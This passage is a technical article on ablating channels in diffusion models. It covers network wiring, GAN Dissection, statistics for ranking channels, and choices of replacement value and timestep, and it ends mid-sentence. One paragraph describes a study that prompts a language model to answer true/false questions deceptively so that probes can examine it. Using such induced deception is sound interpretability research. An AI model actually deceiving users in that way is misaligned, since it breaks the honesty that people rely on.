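# Causal ablation of feature channels in diffusion models

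## Diffusion networks, their channels, and why researchers switch channels off

Diffusion models are neural networks that generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, describes them as the driving force behind today's best generative systems. The network represents a picture as a large stack of numerical maps, called channels. Researchers have found channels whose values rise and fall with some property of the picture, such as an object or an optical illusion. Channel ablation is a common way to check whether such a channel matters. The researcher replaces the channel's values with values that carry no information about the picture, most often zeros, runs the rest of the network as before, and measures what changes.

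What a change (or the lack of one) means depends on how the network is wired, so the wiring comes first.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that much later work builds on. Training starts from real images. For each one, x₀, they pick a timestep t between 1 and 1,000, draw an array ε of Gaussian random numbers of the same size as the image, and mix the two:

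xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

ᾱₜ ("alpha-bar") follows a fixed schedule and falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the image has a weight of about 0.985 at t = 50 and the noise about 0.17, so the image is still easy to see. At t = 500 the weights are about 0.28 and 0.96, and by t = 1,000 almost none of the image remains.

The network receives xₜ and t and is trained to predict ε. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the true noise, averaged over images, timesteps and draws of noise. Putting the predicted noise into the formula and solving for x₀ gives an estimate of the clean image from a single pass through the network.

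Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise at t = 1,000. At each timestep, the network predicts the noise, and the sampler subtracts a small fraction of it, rescales the result and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. The output of each step is the input to the next. Ho and colleagues observed that large-scale features appear first and details last. Later samplers use far fewer steps but follow the same loop.

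A diffusion network uses the same weights at every timestep, but a channel's values change at each step as an image forms. A description of an ablation is therefore incomplete without the timesteps at which the channel is switched off. Because each step starts from the result of the previous one, later steps may repair the damage from an early ablation or make it worse.

### Channels in a U-Net and in a transformer

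Ho and colleagues use a U-Net, an architecture that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed to outline cells and nerve tissue in microscope images. Most of its layers are convolutions, which slide small filters over their input and produce a stack of two-dimensional maps. Each map is a channel. A channel's activation at a given position is a single number, and zeroing the channel means setting its whole map to zero.

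A U-Net has an encoder, a bottleneck and a decoder. The encoder repeatedly halves the resolution of the maps, and in the original design it doubles the number of channels each time. The bottleneck is the low-resolution middle, and the decoder then restores the maps to full size. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, Ho and colleagues used six resolutions, so the smallest maps are 8 by 8 and each position corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Channels at this resolution can represent the layout of a scene but little of its fine texture.

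Texture reaches the decoder through skip connections, which bypass the bottleneck. At each resolution, the U-Net copies the encoder's feature maps and places them alongside the decoder's maps of the same size. If a researcher removes a property from the bottleneck and the picture stays the same, the decoder may have received that property over a skip connection.

Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture used in language models, and concluded that the U-Net's structure is not crucial to image quality. Their diffusion transformer works on a compressed image, as many U-Net models do. A separately trained autoencoder turns a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 positions with four numbers each, and turns the finished grid back into pixels. The transformer cuts the grid into square patches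 and converts each patch into a token, a vector of fixed length. Patches of 2 by 2 give 256 tokens. In the largest model, each token has 1,152 coordinates and passes through 28 blocks. Within a block, an attention layer exchanges information between tokens, and a feedforward layer then processes each token separately.

A channel in this architecture is one of the 1,152 coordinates, taken across all tokens. It holds 256 values at a given block and timestep, one for each token. Because the tokens come from a 16 by 16 grid of patches, these values can be laid out as a map, much like a U-Net channel. The number of tokens is the same in every block, so there is no bottleneck.

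Transformers rely on residual connections, which add a block's output to its input instead of replacing it. The appendix of *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) gives the update as

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + αₖ · Dₖ(zₖ, t)

where zₖ holds the token vectors entering block k, Dₖ is what the block computes, and αₖ is a set of scaling factors that the network derives from the timestep and from the class label or text prompt. The value of a channel after fifteen blocks is therefore its starting value plus fifteen contributions. Zeroing the channel at that point erases the whole sum, whereas zeroing it in the output of block 15 alone, before the addition, erases one contribution and leaves the rest. In either case block 16 can add to the same coordinate again. The residual blocks in the U-Net of Ho and colleagues raise the same issue.

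### Responding to a property and being used

A channel responds to a property if its activation differs between images that have the property and images that lack it, which researchers can establish by observing the network as it runs. The model uses the channel for some behaviour if a different channel value would have changed that behaviour, and testing this requires an intervention. The distinction matters in practice. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026), a study of channels that respond to visual illusions, cites earlier work on language models in which researchers erased linguistic properties they could read off the activations and found that the model's behaviour did not depend on several of them.

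"Used" can mean either necessary or sufficient. A set of channels is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the researcher removes the set and lets everything else compute as usual. The set is sufficient if the researcher can produce the behaviour in a run that would otherwise lack it by giving those channels the values they normally take when the behaviour is present. Ablation tests necessity, and injection, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, tests sufficiency. Necessity and sufficiency are usually matters of degree, and both depend on the images and on the readout, the quantity measured afterwards.

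An invented network with three channels shows how these ideas come apart. Let p be 1 for an image with a tree and 0 for an image without one. Channels A and B each copy p. Channel C sits one layer later, receives p over a skip connection, and computes max(0, p − B), so it stays at zero as long as B is doing its work. The amount of tree in the finished picture is B + C. Nothing reads A. For an image with a tree, the possible removals that matter are these:

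| Channels set to zero | A | B | C | Tree in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Channel A responds perfectly to trees but has no effect on the picture. Channel B supplies the entire tree in the normal run, but removing it doesn't change the picture either, because channel C then supplies the tree instead. Someone who removes one channel at a time and looks only at the picture therefore cannot tell A from B. The tree disappears only when B and C are removed together. Removing every channel that responds to trees would not achieve this, because C is at zero in all normal runs and no ranking by response would identify it.

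Two other measurements distinguish A from B. In an image without a tree, setting B to 1 produces a tree and setting A to 1 does not, so B is sufficient but not necessary for a tree. Measuring C instead of the picture shows that C jumps from 0 to 1 when B is ablated, so B was affecting something downstream. If ablating a channel leaves the output unchanged, that is therefore rather weak evidence that the model doesn't use the channel.

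A visible effect can also be misleading. Zeroing a channel that sets the overall contrast of every picture would remove the trees along with everything else, so the channel would count as necessary for trees even though its effect is not specific to them.

### Origin of the method: GAN Dissection

Researchers developed this kind of test on generative adversarial networks (GANs), before diffusion models became the dominant image generators. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) explains that a GAN consists of a generator, which turns a random vector into a picture, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish such pictures from real ones. The two train against each other. GANs are now mostly of historical interest here, but researchers still use the experimental design.

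Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generators trained on scenes such as churches, kitchens and conference rooms. They observed that a layer of the generator holds everything needed to produce the picture, so it must contain information about every visible object, and finding that information proves little. They asked whether particular channels (which they call units) stand for particular objects, and whether those channels produce the objects or merely correlate with them.

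The first stage, dissection, measures correlation. A separate segmentation network labels every pixel of a generated picture as tree, sofa, window and so on. Bau and colleagues enlarged each channel's map to the size of the picture, marked the positions where its activation exceeded a threshold, and compared the marked area with the area of each object class. The score is the overlap of the two areas divided by their union, so a perfect match scores 1. One channel in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, and it matched tables of different colours and materials, seen from different viewpoints. In that layer, 31 of the 512 channels matched tables or parts of tables. Channels that matched objects were common in the middle layers and nearly absent from the first convolutional layer. In the last layers, channels matched edges, colours and materials instead.

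The second stage intervenes. Bau and colleagues forced a set of channels U to zero, which gives an altered picture xₐ, and separately forced the same channels to a fixed value typical of the object, which gives a picture xᵢ. They then defined the average causal effect of U on an object class c as

δ(U→c) = E[s(xᵢ)] − E[s(xₐ)]

Here s is 1 where the segmentation network detects class c and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over pictures and positions. They also divide by how common the class is, so that rare and common objects can be compared.

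The formula combines a test of sufficiency and a test of necessity into one number, which may not show which test produced the effect. Suppose half of the images in the invented network above contain a tree. Without the division by frequency, channel A has an effect of 0, and B and C together have an effect of 1. Channel B alone scores 0.5, all of which comes from forcing it on, since that puts a tree in every image. Forcing it to zero leaves trees in half of the images, as before.

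Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one channel, so they had to search for sets of channels. They could not test every set, because 512 channels allow more than 10³⁵ different sets of 20. Instead, they gave each channel a setting between 0 (left alone) and 1 (fully forced) and used gradient descent to find the settings that maximized the average causal effect, with a penalty to keep the set small. They then ranked the channels by their final settings. In a generator of church images, removing more of the top-ranked channels for trees removed more of the trees while the buildings stayed.

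In conference rooms, zeroing 20 of the 512 channels removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were zeroed. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. In bedrooms, though, windows were about as hard to remove as chairs were in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty reflects how much choice the model has learned it has about including an object, since a conference room is more or less defined by its chairs. A more mundane possibility, based on the invented network, is that more than 20 channels carry chairs and the remaining ones compensate for the loss. The removals alone don't show which explanation is right.

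Bau and colleagues also picked out by eye 20 channels that seemed to cause visual glitches and zeroed them. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures the statistical distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better), fell from 43.16 to 27.14. As a control, an early version of one that later work relies on, they zeroed 20 random channels, which left the distance at 43.17. The effect is large and specific, but the test pictures activated the glitch channels strongly, so there may have been more to remove by zeroing them than by zeroing a random set.

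The effect of switching channels on depended on the surroundings. The same 20 "door" channels, forced on at a single position, produced a door on a building, in a size and style that suited the building, but produced nothing in the sky or on a tree. In a short follow-up, *On the Units of GANs*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) traced the change through the later layers. The change grew up to the twelfth layer, and at the final feature layer it was stronger near buildings than near trees or sky. They could not say how the later layers suppress a door. An intervention can evidently alter a network's internal activations without changing the picture.

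The method is harder to interpret in diffusion models because they have many more places where something like channel C could sit. A GAN generator of this kind runs once, and the whole image passes through each layer in turn, so the channels of one layer are all there is to remove at that point. In a U-Net, skip connections bypass the bottleneck. In a transformer, later blocks can restore a coordinate that an earlier ablation cleared. Sampling is also a loop, and each timestep passes the next a partly finished image that may already show the property in question.

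## Ranking and selecting channels by effect size

The most direct way to find the channels behind a behaviour is to remove each one in turn and look at the finished images. With 512 channels, 35 test images and 50 sampling steps, this takes 896,000 passes through the network, and it still misses any channel whose loss another channel compensates for. Researchers therefore usually rank the channels first by how clearly each one responds to the property of interest, then ablate the top-ranked channels as a group. The ranking may need only one pass per image, but it relies on the assumption that channels that respond to a property also produce it, and that assumption has a mixed record.

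### From activations to a list of channels

The researcher starts by choosing two conditions that differ in the property and in as little else as possible. These can be an image with the property and an edited copy without it, or two regions of the same image. Ranka and Chopra compared two regions of each image that have the same physical colour but look different to people because of their surroundings, so a single pass yields both measurements under the same noise and at the same timestep. When the conditions are separate images, it makes sense to add the same noise to both, because different noise would create differences unrelated to the property.

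Next, the researcher reduces each channel's map to one number per condition, usually the average activation over the region. This average is crude at low resolution. When Ranka and Chopra also tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, the regions of 21 of 50 images covered no position on the bottleneck's 8 by 8 maps.

If aᵢ is the channel's activation for image i where the property is present, and bᵢ its activation in the control condition, the difference for that image is

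yᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ

With 35 images, each channel has 35 differences. The researcher divides their average by a measure of spread to get the effect size, then selects the channels whose effect size passes a threshold. The threshold normally applies to the absolute value, because a channel that is reliably weaker where the property is present also distinguishes the two conditions.

### Three ways to standardise a difference

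Let M be the mean of the n differences. The paired form of Cohen's d divides it by the standard deviation of those same differences:

d = M / S, where S = √( Σ(yᵢ − M)² / (n − 1) )

Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls this form d_z to distinguish it from the d for two independent groups, which divides by their pooled standard deviation.

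Small samples tend to overstate effect sizes. Hedges' g shrinks d to correct for this, and for paired data the usual correction is

g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(n − 1) − 1))

Glass's delta divides the same mean by the standard deviation of the control condition alone:

Δ = M / S_b

According to *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis*, the reason for using only the control condition is that a treatment may change the spread of the values as well as their average, and the change in spread shouldn't affect the effect size.

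Suppose a channel has activations of 6, 13, 7, 16 and 8 in the first region of five images, and 4, 10, 6, 12 and 8 in the control region. The differences are 2, 3, 1, 4 and 0, with a mean of 2. Their squared deviations from the mean add up to 10. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.58, so d = 2 / 1.58 = 1.26. The correction factor for five images is 0.8, which gives a g of about 1.01. With 35 images the factor is 0.98, so the choice between d and g hardly matters. Glass's delta divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the control values, 3.16, which gives 0.63. Treating the two sets of activations as unrelated groups would give a d of 0.53.

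The effect size for the same channel on the same images thus ranges from 0.53 to 1.26. Most of the gap comes from the pairing. Images with a high value in one region also have a high value in the other, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared variation from the denominator. According to Lakens, if both conditions have the same standard deviation and their values correlate at r, the paired d equals the unpaired d divided by √(2(1 − r)). At r = 0.9, a paired d of 0.5 corresponds to an unpaired d of 0.22.

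When choosing a threshold, researchers often borrow the statistician Jacob Cohen's labels of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and recommends them only where no related findings exist for comparison. A channel with a paired d of 0.5 may show only a modest difference compared with its ordinary variation between images.

### What a threshold admits by chance

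A channel with no true effect on the property will still show some average difference in a finite set of images. The probability that it passes a threshold on d can be calculated from the paired t statistic, which equals d × √n. With 35 images, a d of 0.5 corresponds to t = 2.96. A channel with no true effect reaches that value in either direction about 0.56% of the time, so about 3 of 512 independent channels pass by chance. With a threshold of 0.2, 24.5% pass, or about 125 of the 512. Reducing the number of images to 10 raises the number that pass the 0.5 threshold from about 3 to about 76.

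The calculation assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution. It gives the right average number of null channels that pass even if the channels aren't independent. But channels in a network tend to be correlated, so the actual number may vary widely between experiments, from none in one to dozens in another.

Chance in this sense explains little of what Ranka and Chopra found at the layer where they ablated channels. Of the layer's 512 channels, 341 had an effect size above 0.2, and 140 had one above 0.5.

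The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common way to correct for testing many channels at once, divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. For an error rate of 5% and 512 channels, each channel must reach a p-value (the probability of so large an effect under pure chance) of about 0.0001. With 35 images, that means a d of at least about 0.75. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k / 512, and keeps every channel up to the last one that passes. This aims to hold the expected share of false entries in the list at 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg is better suited to ablating a large set of channels, where a few useless ones do little harm, but a claim about one particular channel calls for Bonferroni. The 140 channels above would all pass Benjamini–Hochberg.

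A permutation test does not assume normality. The researcher swaps the two condition labels in a random subset of images, which flips the sign of those images' differences, then recomputes all the effect sizes and records the largest. Repeating this thousands of times gives the distribution of the largest effect expected by chance. Ranka and Chopra ran 10,000 rounds over 246 combinations of layer and timestep, and the largest |d| stayed below 0.69 in 95% of the rounds.

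These corrections protect only against chance. The largest |d| in that search was 1.75, far beyond anything in the permuted data, but it came from timestep 900. Ranka and Chopra explain that gradients in the noisy background at that timestep leak into the small regions and create differences unrelated to illusions. They also ran images of random pixels through the network with the same regions marked. At timestep 50, two bottleneck layers gave a d of about −0.7 with no illusion in the picture. The shape and position of the regions can evidently produce a sizeable effect, so zero is a doubtful baseline for the chance calculation. Those figures describe whole layers, but a single channel's d could result from position in the same way. A safer selection rule would compare each channel's d with its d on control images that have the same regions.

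### Choosing and testing on the same images

Selection also inflates the measured effect sizes of channels that do respond. If a channel's true d is 0.4, its measured d on 35 images varies by about 0.18 from sample to sample and exceeds a threshold of 0.5 roughly 30% of the time. When it does, the measured d averages about 0.6, but remeasuring the channel on new images would give 0.4 on average.

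*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for people who write or review scientific papers, calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In its neuroscience example, researchers find no overall change in a population of neurons after a manipulation, then split the neurons by their earlier activity and find that the quiet ones became more active. Neurons that happened to be quiet in the first recording would tend to be more active in the second even without the manipulation.

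Circularity also affects the second stage of an ablation study. If a channel was selected partly because of quirks in the 35 images, removing it also removes those quirks, so the drop measured on those images looks larger than it would on others. Selecting channels on some images and measuring the drop on others avoids this problem. Ranka and Chopra reported a mean reduction of 43.8% on the images they had used for selection and a median reduction of 21.8% on held-out images, though the switch from mean to median may explain part of the difference.

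Near-copies of an image also let weaker channels pass a significance test. They barely change d, but they raise n and therefore t. The collection Ranka and Chopra used has 72 pictures, 35 of which are mirror images of others. At the usual 5% level, a channel needs a d of 0.34 with 35 images but only 0.24 with 72, even though the mirrored pictures add little new information. When Ranka and Chopra selected channels by statistical significance, including all 72 pictures raised the measured effect of the ablation by 89%, so they used only the 35 originals.

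Choosing the layer and timestep is also a form of selection. Brain researchers face the same problem when they set the time window for a test after seeing the recordings. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) links it to the multiple-comparisons problem, which the paper describes as a likely cause of failed replications. Naming the layer in advance removes this source of bias if the researcher sticks to it.

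### Consistency, size and influence

Even an unbiased d measures only how consistently a channel distinguishes two conditions. Multiplying all of a channel's values by 1,000 leaves its d unchanged. A tiny difference that recurs in every image can get a higher d than a huge one that varies a lot between images.

One common alternative is to rank channels by mean magnitude, the average absolute activation, which needs no second condition. Researchers use it for channels with very large activations in transformers. However, it also selects channels that hold the same large value for every image. Zeroing one of these can ruin the output because later layers have adapted to the constant, but the damage has no particular link to the property under study.

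Gradient-based attribution starts from the readout R instead. It computes how fast R changes when channel i changes slightly, and averages the absolute value over the images:

Gᵢ = E[ |∂R / ∂aᵢ| ]

Computing the gradient requires a backward pass through the network, as in training. The gradient gives the slope at the channel's current value, but ablation moves the channel all the way to zero. A channel that is already near zero can have a steep slope even though ablating it would barely change its value.

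This example uses four invented channels to show how far the rankings can diverge. The readout is a weighted sum of the channels, so its gradient with respect to each channel is that channel's weight.

| Channel | Mean activation | Mean difference | d | Weight in the readout | Readout difference lost when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 10 |
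| 3 | 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.05 |

Channel 1 has the highest d, channel 3 the largest magnitude and channel 4 the steepest gradient. Channel 2 ranks first on none of these measures, but it accounts for nearly all of the difference in the readout. A threshold of 0.5 on d selects channels 1 and 3, and removing both reduces the total difference of 10.07 by only 0.02. A researcher might wrongly conclude from this that the network doesn't use the property, because the threshold excluded channel 2.

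Multiplying the weight by the mean difference would put channel 2 first. In a real network, the corresponding product of gradient and activation only approximates the effect of ablation, because the gradient changes as the channel moves towards zero, but it at least accounts for both the channel's activation and how later layers use it. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on GANs by optimising the causal effect directly, though their search required much more computation.

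### Selectivity and importance in image classifiers

The question of whether responsive channels are important ones came up in 2018 over image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit (a channel, in convolutional networks) a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

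μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its mean over all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that is active for a single class and 0 for a unit with the same average for every class. They then zeroed units one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images grew.

In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and its importance was 0.095, close to none. In a convolutional network for small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and in later layers the two measures were unrelated. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying networks through their most selective units may mislead, but noted that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for simpler features.

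*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed that the measured effect of removing a unit depends heavily on the readout, because large losses on a few classes nearly disappear in the average over all classes. Removing a unit that responded to beds from a scene classifier lowered accuracy over all 365 scene classes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

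Zhou and colleagues agreed with Morcos and colleagues that removing selective units does no more damage to overall accuracy than removing others. But a unit's selectivity did predict the largest drop in accuracy that removing it caused in any one class. The largest of 365 drops will be above zero even for a unit that matters to no class in particular, so they also removed random directions (random mixtures of units) and found smaller drops. Given only a unit's selectivity values, a simple classifier correctly named the most damaged of the 365 classes in 38% of cases, on networks it had not seen before.

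Someone who selects a diffusion model's channels by their response to trees and then measures only overall image quality may find no effect from ablating them, for the same reason that ablating the bed unit barely changes overall accuracy.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes the conflicting results on selective units to removing units one at a time, since other units may carry the same information. It also cites a study in which removing units selective for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing less selective ones. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a different test, in which Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. The networks didn't need selective units and sometimes did better without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity does matter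 early in training, which ablating units in the finished network could not have revealed.

### Two tests in language models

Two studies from 2026 tested the assumption more closely in language models. Both used the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a probe, a linear classifier that tells true statements from false ones by the model's activations. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe, and again by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small overlap, and the rank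 correlation over all features was 0.10.

They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed:

| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| chosen by match with the probe and by activation | 17.6% |
| near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| top of the probe ranking | 6.1% |
| top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% |
| random | 0.8% |

Neither ranking did well alone, so a useful ranking has to combine two kinds of information, as in the invented example. The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the poor results. Removing the top probe features took away 13.9% of the activation's length, while removing the features near the top of both lists took away only 5.7% but changed twice as many answers.

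The study covers one layer of one model, and its probe ranking differs from a ranking by d because it uses only a feature's direction, not how strongly the feature responds. The most successful set did take activation into account, which makes it somewhat closer to a selection by response. The result is therefore evidence against relying on a feature's match with a probe, but only indirect evidence against selecting channels by effect size.

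Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, examined the language model GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For each of 16 names, he found at least one feature with an average activation of 30 to 52 when that name was the answer and 0 to 7 when it was the other person in the sentence. These features would pass a selection threshold based on any effect size. Yet after he removed fifteen of them at once, the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one in 98.4% of the sentences, and the average margin between them fell only from 3.71 to 3.33.

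Munigety concludes that the features contribute but aren't necessary, and that the model has redundant pathways. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that most sentences lost only one relevant feature even when ten or fifteen were removed. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, and removing any one of them lowered the margin by about 0.67 for its own name and hardly at all for the others. If the 16 names are equally common, removing all ten should lower the average margin by about 0.42, close to the 0.39 he measured. A proper test of necessity would remove every feature that responds to "Mary" and then measure the effect only on sentences about Mary.

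Among those ten features, the more selective ones tended to have less influence. Munigety measured selectivity by dividing each feature's mean activation when its name was the answer by its mean activation when it was not. This ratio correlated at −0.56 with the damage from removal, and removing the two features with the highest ratios, 321 and 165, did the least damage. A correlation of that size among ten features would arise by chance about one time in eleven, so the result does not establish a negative relation. It also does not support the idea that the most selective features are the most influential.

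A feature's influence also changed with the wording. When Munigety rephrased the sentences, the average damage from removing one of the ten features fell from 0.89 to 0.42, although the features remained nearly as active as before, at 27 to 44.

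## Ways of removing a channel

Ablation changes only the activations that one layer passes to the next, not the network's weights. The researcher must choose what to replace those activations with, at which timesteps, and at which point in the network. Any of these choices can change the result.

### The operation in code

PyTorch, the software library behind most of these models, lets a researcher attach a small function, or hook, to any layer. Each time the layer finishes, PyTorch hands its output to the hook and passes on whatever the hook returns. An ablation needs one line:

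```python
def hook(layer, inputs, output):
    return mask * output + (1 - mask) * replacement
```

The mask holds one number per channel, 0 for the selected channels and 1 for the rest, and applies it at every position on the channel's map. If the replacement is zero, the second term vanishes and the hook multiplies the output by the mask. A useful test of the code is to set the mask to all ones, which should leave the model's behavior unchanged. Kousar and Zia (2026) ran such a check in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, a study that removes blocks from image classifiers, and got identical predictions.

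### Four replacement values

Let a(x) be the channel's activation on input x, and let X′ be another input, picked at random. Researchers mostly choose among these replacements:

- Zero ablation: a(x) → 0
- Mean ablation: a(x) → E[a(X′)], the average over a reference set of inputs
- Resample ablation: a(x) → a(X′), the value from one other input
- Optimal ablation: a(x) → a\*, the constant that disturbs the model's output least

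Optimal ablation comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They define the constant as

a\* = argmin_c E[ L( M(X, c), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the output of the full model, M(X, c) is its output with the channel fixed at c, and L measures how much the two outputs differ. No formula gives a\* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. In a diffusion model, a natural choice for L would be the squared difference between the two noise predictions.

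None of these replacements depends on x, so each one removes everything the channel carried about that input. Li and Janson call this total ablation. Adding random noise to the activation is only partial, because the result still depends on the original value. Counterfactual ablation, which copies the value from an edited version of the same image, is also partial. It removes what the edit changed and keeps the rest, which can be useful for studying one property.

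Suppose a channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and its values follow a normal distribution. About 95% of them lie between 3 and 7. Zero is five standard deviations below the mean, and a value that low would turn up about once in 3.5 million. The later layers have had practically no training on it. A value of 5 is as ordinary as a value of this channel can be. The typical size of the change (the root mean square over inputs) differs accordingly:

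| Replacement | Value | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5.10 |
| Mean | 5 | 1.00 |
| Resample | another input's value | 1.41 |
| Optimal | depends on later layers | at least 1.00 |

Resampling a channel changes it more than replacing it with its mean, because both the old and new values vary. The optimal constant, a\*, need not equal the mean. For example, if the next layer responds only to the amount by which the channel exceeds 5, and L is the squared error, a\* is about 5.4.

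*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, describes the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting an activation into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the example, the average accounts for 25 of the 26 units of squared change that zeroing causes, although it carries no information about the particular image. The two methods are identical for a channel whose mean is zero.

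A diffusion model also needs a separate mean for each timestep. If a channel has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 5 at timestep 50 and 1 at timestep 900, the pooled mean of 3 is two standard deviations off at both. The researcher must choose between one mean for the whole map and one for each position. Using a mean for each position preserves the average layout of the training images, such as sky at the top, and removes only how this image differs from that layout.

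### How much the replacement matters

Li and Janson compared the methods in GPT-2 small, on the same kind of sentence that Munigety used, where the model has to name the right person. They ablated attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and feedforward layers one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Optimal ablation can't, by definition, do more damage than another total ablation, so only the size of the gap is informative. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing.

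All these methods delete the same information. On this account, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from spoofing rather than from the deletion. Spoofing is Li and Janson's term for the replacement value acting as false information. Setting the channel above to zero might affect later layers in the same way as an extremely unusual picture.

The choice of replacement also affected which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces activations with those from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zeroing, 0.83 for both the mean and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. They acknowledge that a well-chosen constant may activate mechanisms that the model did not use before. Optimal ablation may therefore understate a component's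 normal role.

Later comparisons found smaller differences in some settings. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered for school mathematics. Performance fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with their means, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of the test data. The choice between zeros and means may not matter much for components with such a large effect.

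*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.60 when zeros replaced the head's output and 0.75 when means did, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Resampled and random Gaussian values gave scores in between. Ranking heads by the effect of joint removal scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements, so removing heads together mattered more here than the choice of replacement value.

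In one of Kousar and Zia's image classifiers, resampling lowered accuracy more than mean ablation did, as the arithmetic above would suggest. Mean ablation of a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and resampling lowered it by 0.18 points more than that. Accuracy was significantly lower under resampling for seven of the twelve blocks and significantly higher for none. The two methods still ranked the blocks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

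Mean ablation is a sensible default on this evidence, but in the preliminary experiments of *Thinking Sparks!* it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) used mean ablation for its main results and repeated the tests with zero ablation as a harsher check, which seems a good compromise. These comparisons all come from language models and image classifiers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to diffusion models.

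### Choosing timesteps

A hook runs whenever its layer runs, so the ablation applies at every timestep unless the code restricts it. Its effect depends heavily on which timesteps it covers.

In their control runs, Ranka and Chopra added noise to an image up to a chosen timestep, let the model reconstruct it with and without 140 random bottleneck channels, and compared the two results. The mean squared difference was about 80 times larger when reconstruction started at timestep 900 than at timestep 50. At 50 the model can alter only fine detail, whereas at 900 it has to produce nearly the whole image.

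Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, studied prompts with two concepts in which one crowds out the other. For a prompt that asks for a pouch with the Colosseum on it, the word "pouch" received strong attention at the first denoising step. Within about ten steps the area where it had the most attention had shrunk sharply, and the finished image had no pouch. An ablation that started after those steps would probably come too late to bring the pouch back. (Jeong and Lee number the first denoising step 50, whereas timestep 50 in Ranka and Chopra's numbering comes near the end of the process.)

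Later steps can repair a change or make it worse, depending on what the change looks like. If the ablation leaves something that resembles noise, the next step may remove it. If the ablation makes a vague shape look more like a house than a tree, later steps will add windows and a roof.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let an ablation add a change of size 1 at each step where it is active, always in the same direction, and let every later step multiply the accumulated change by a fixed factor. After 20 steps, the final change is:

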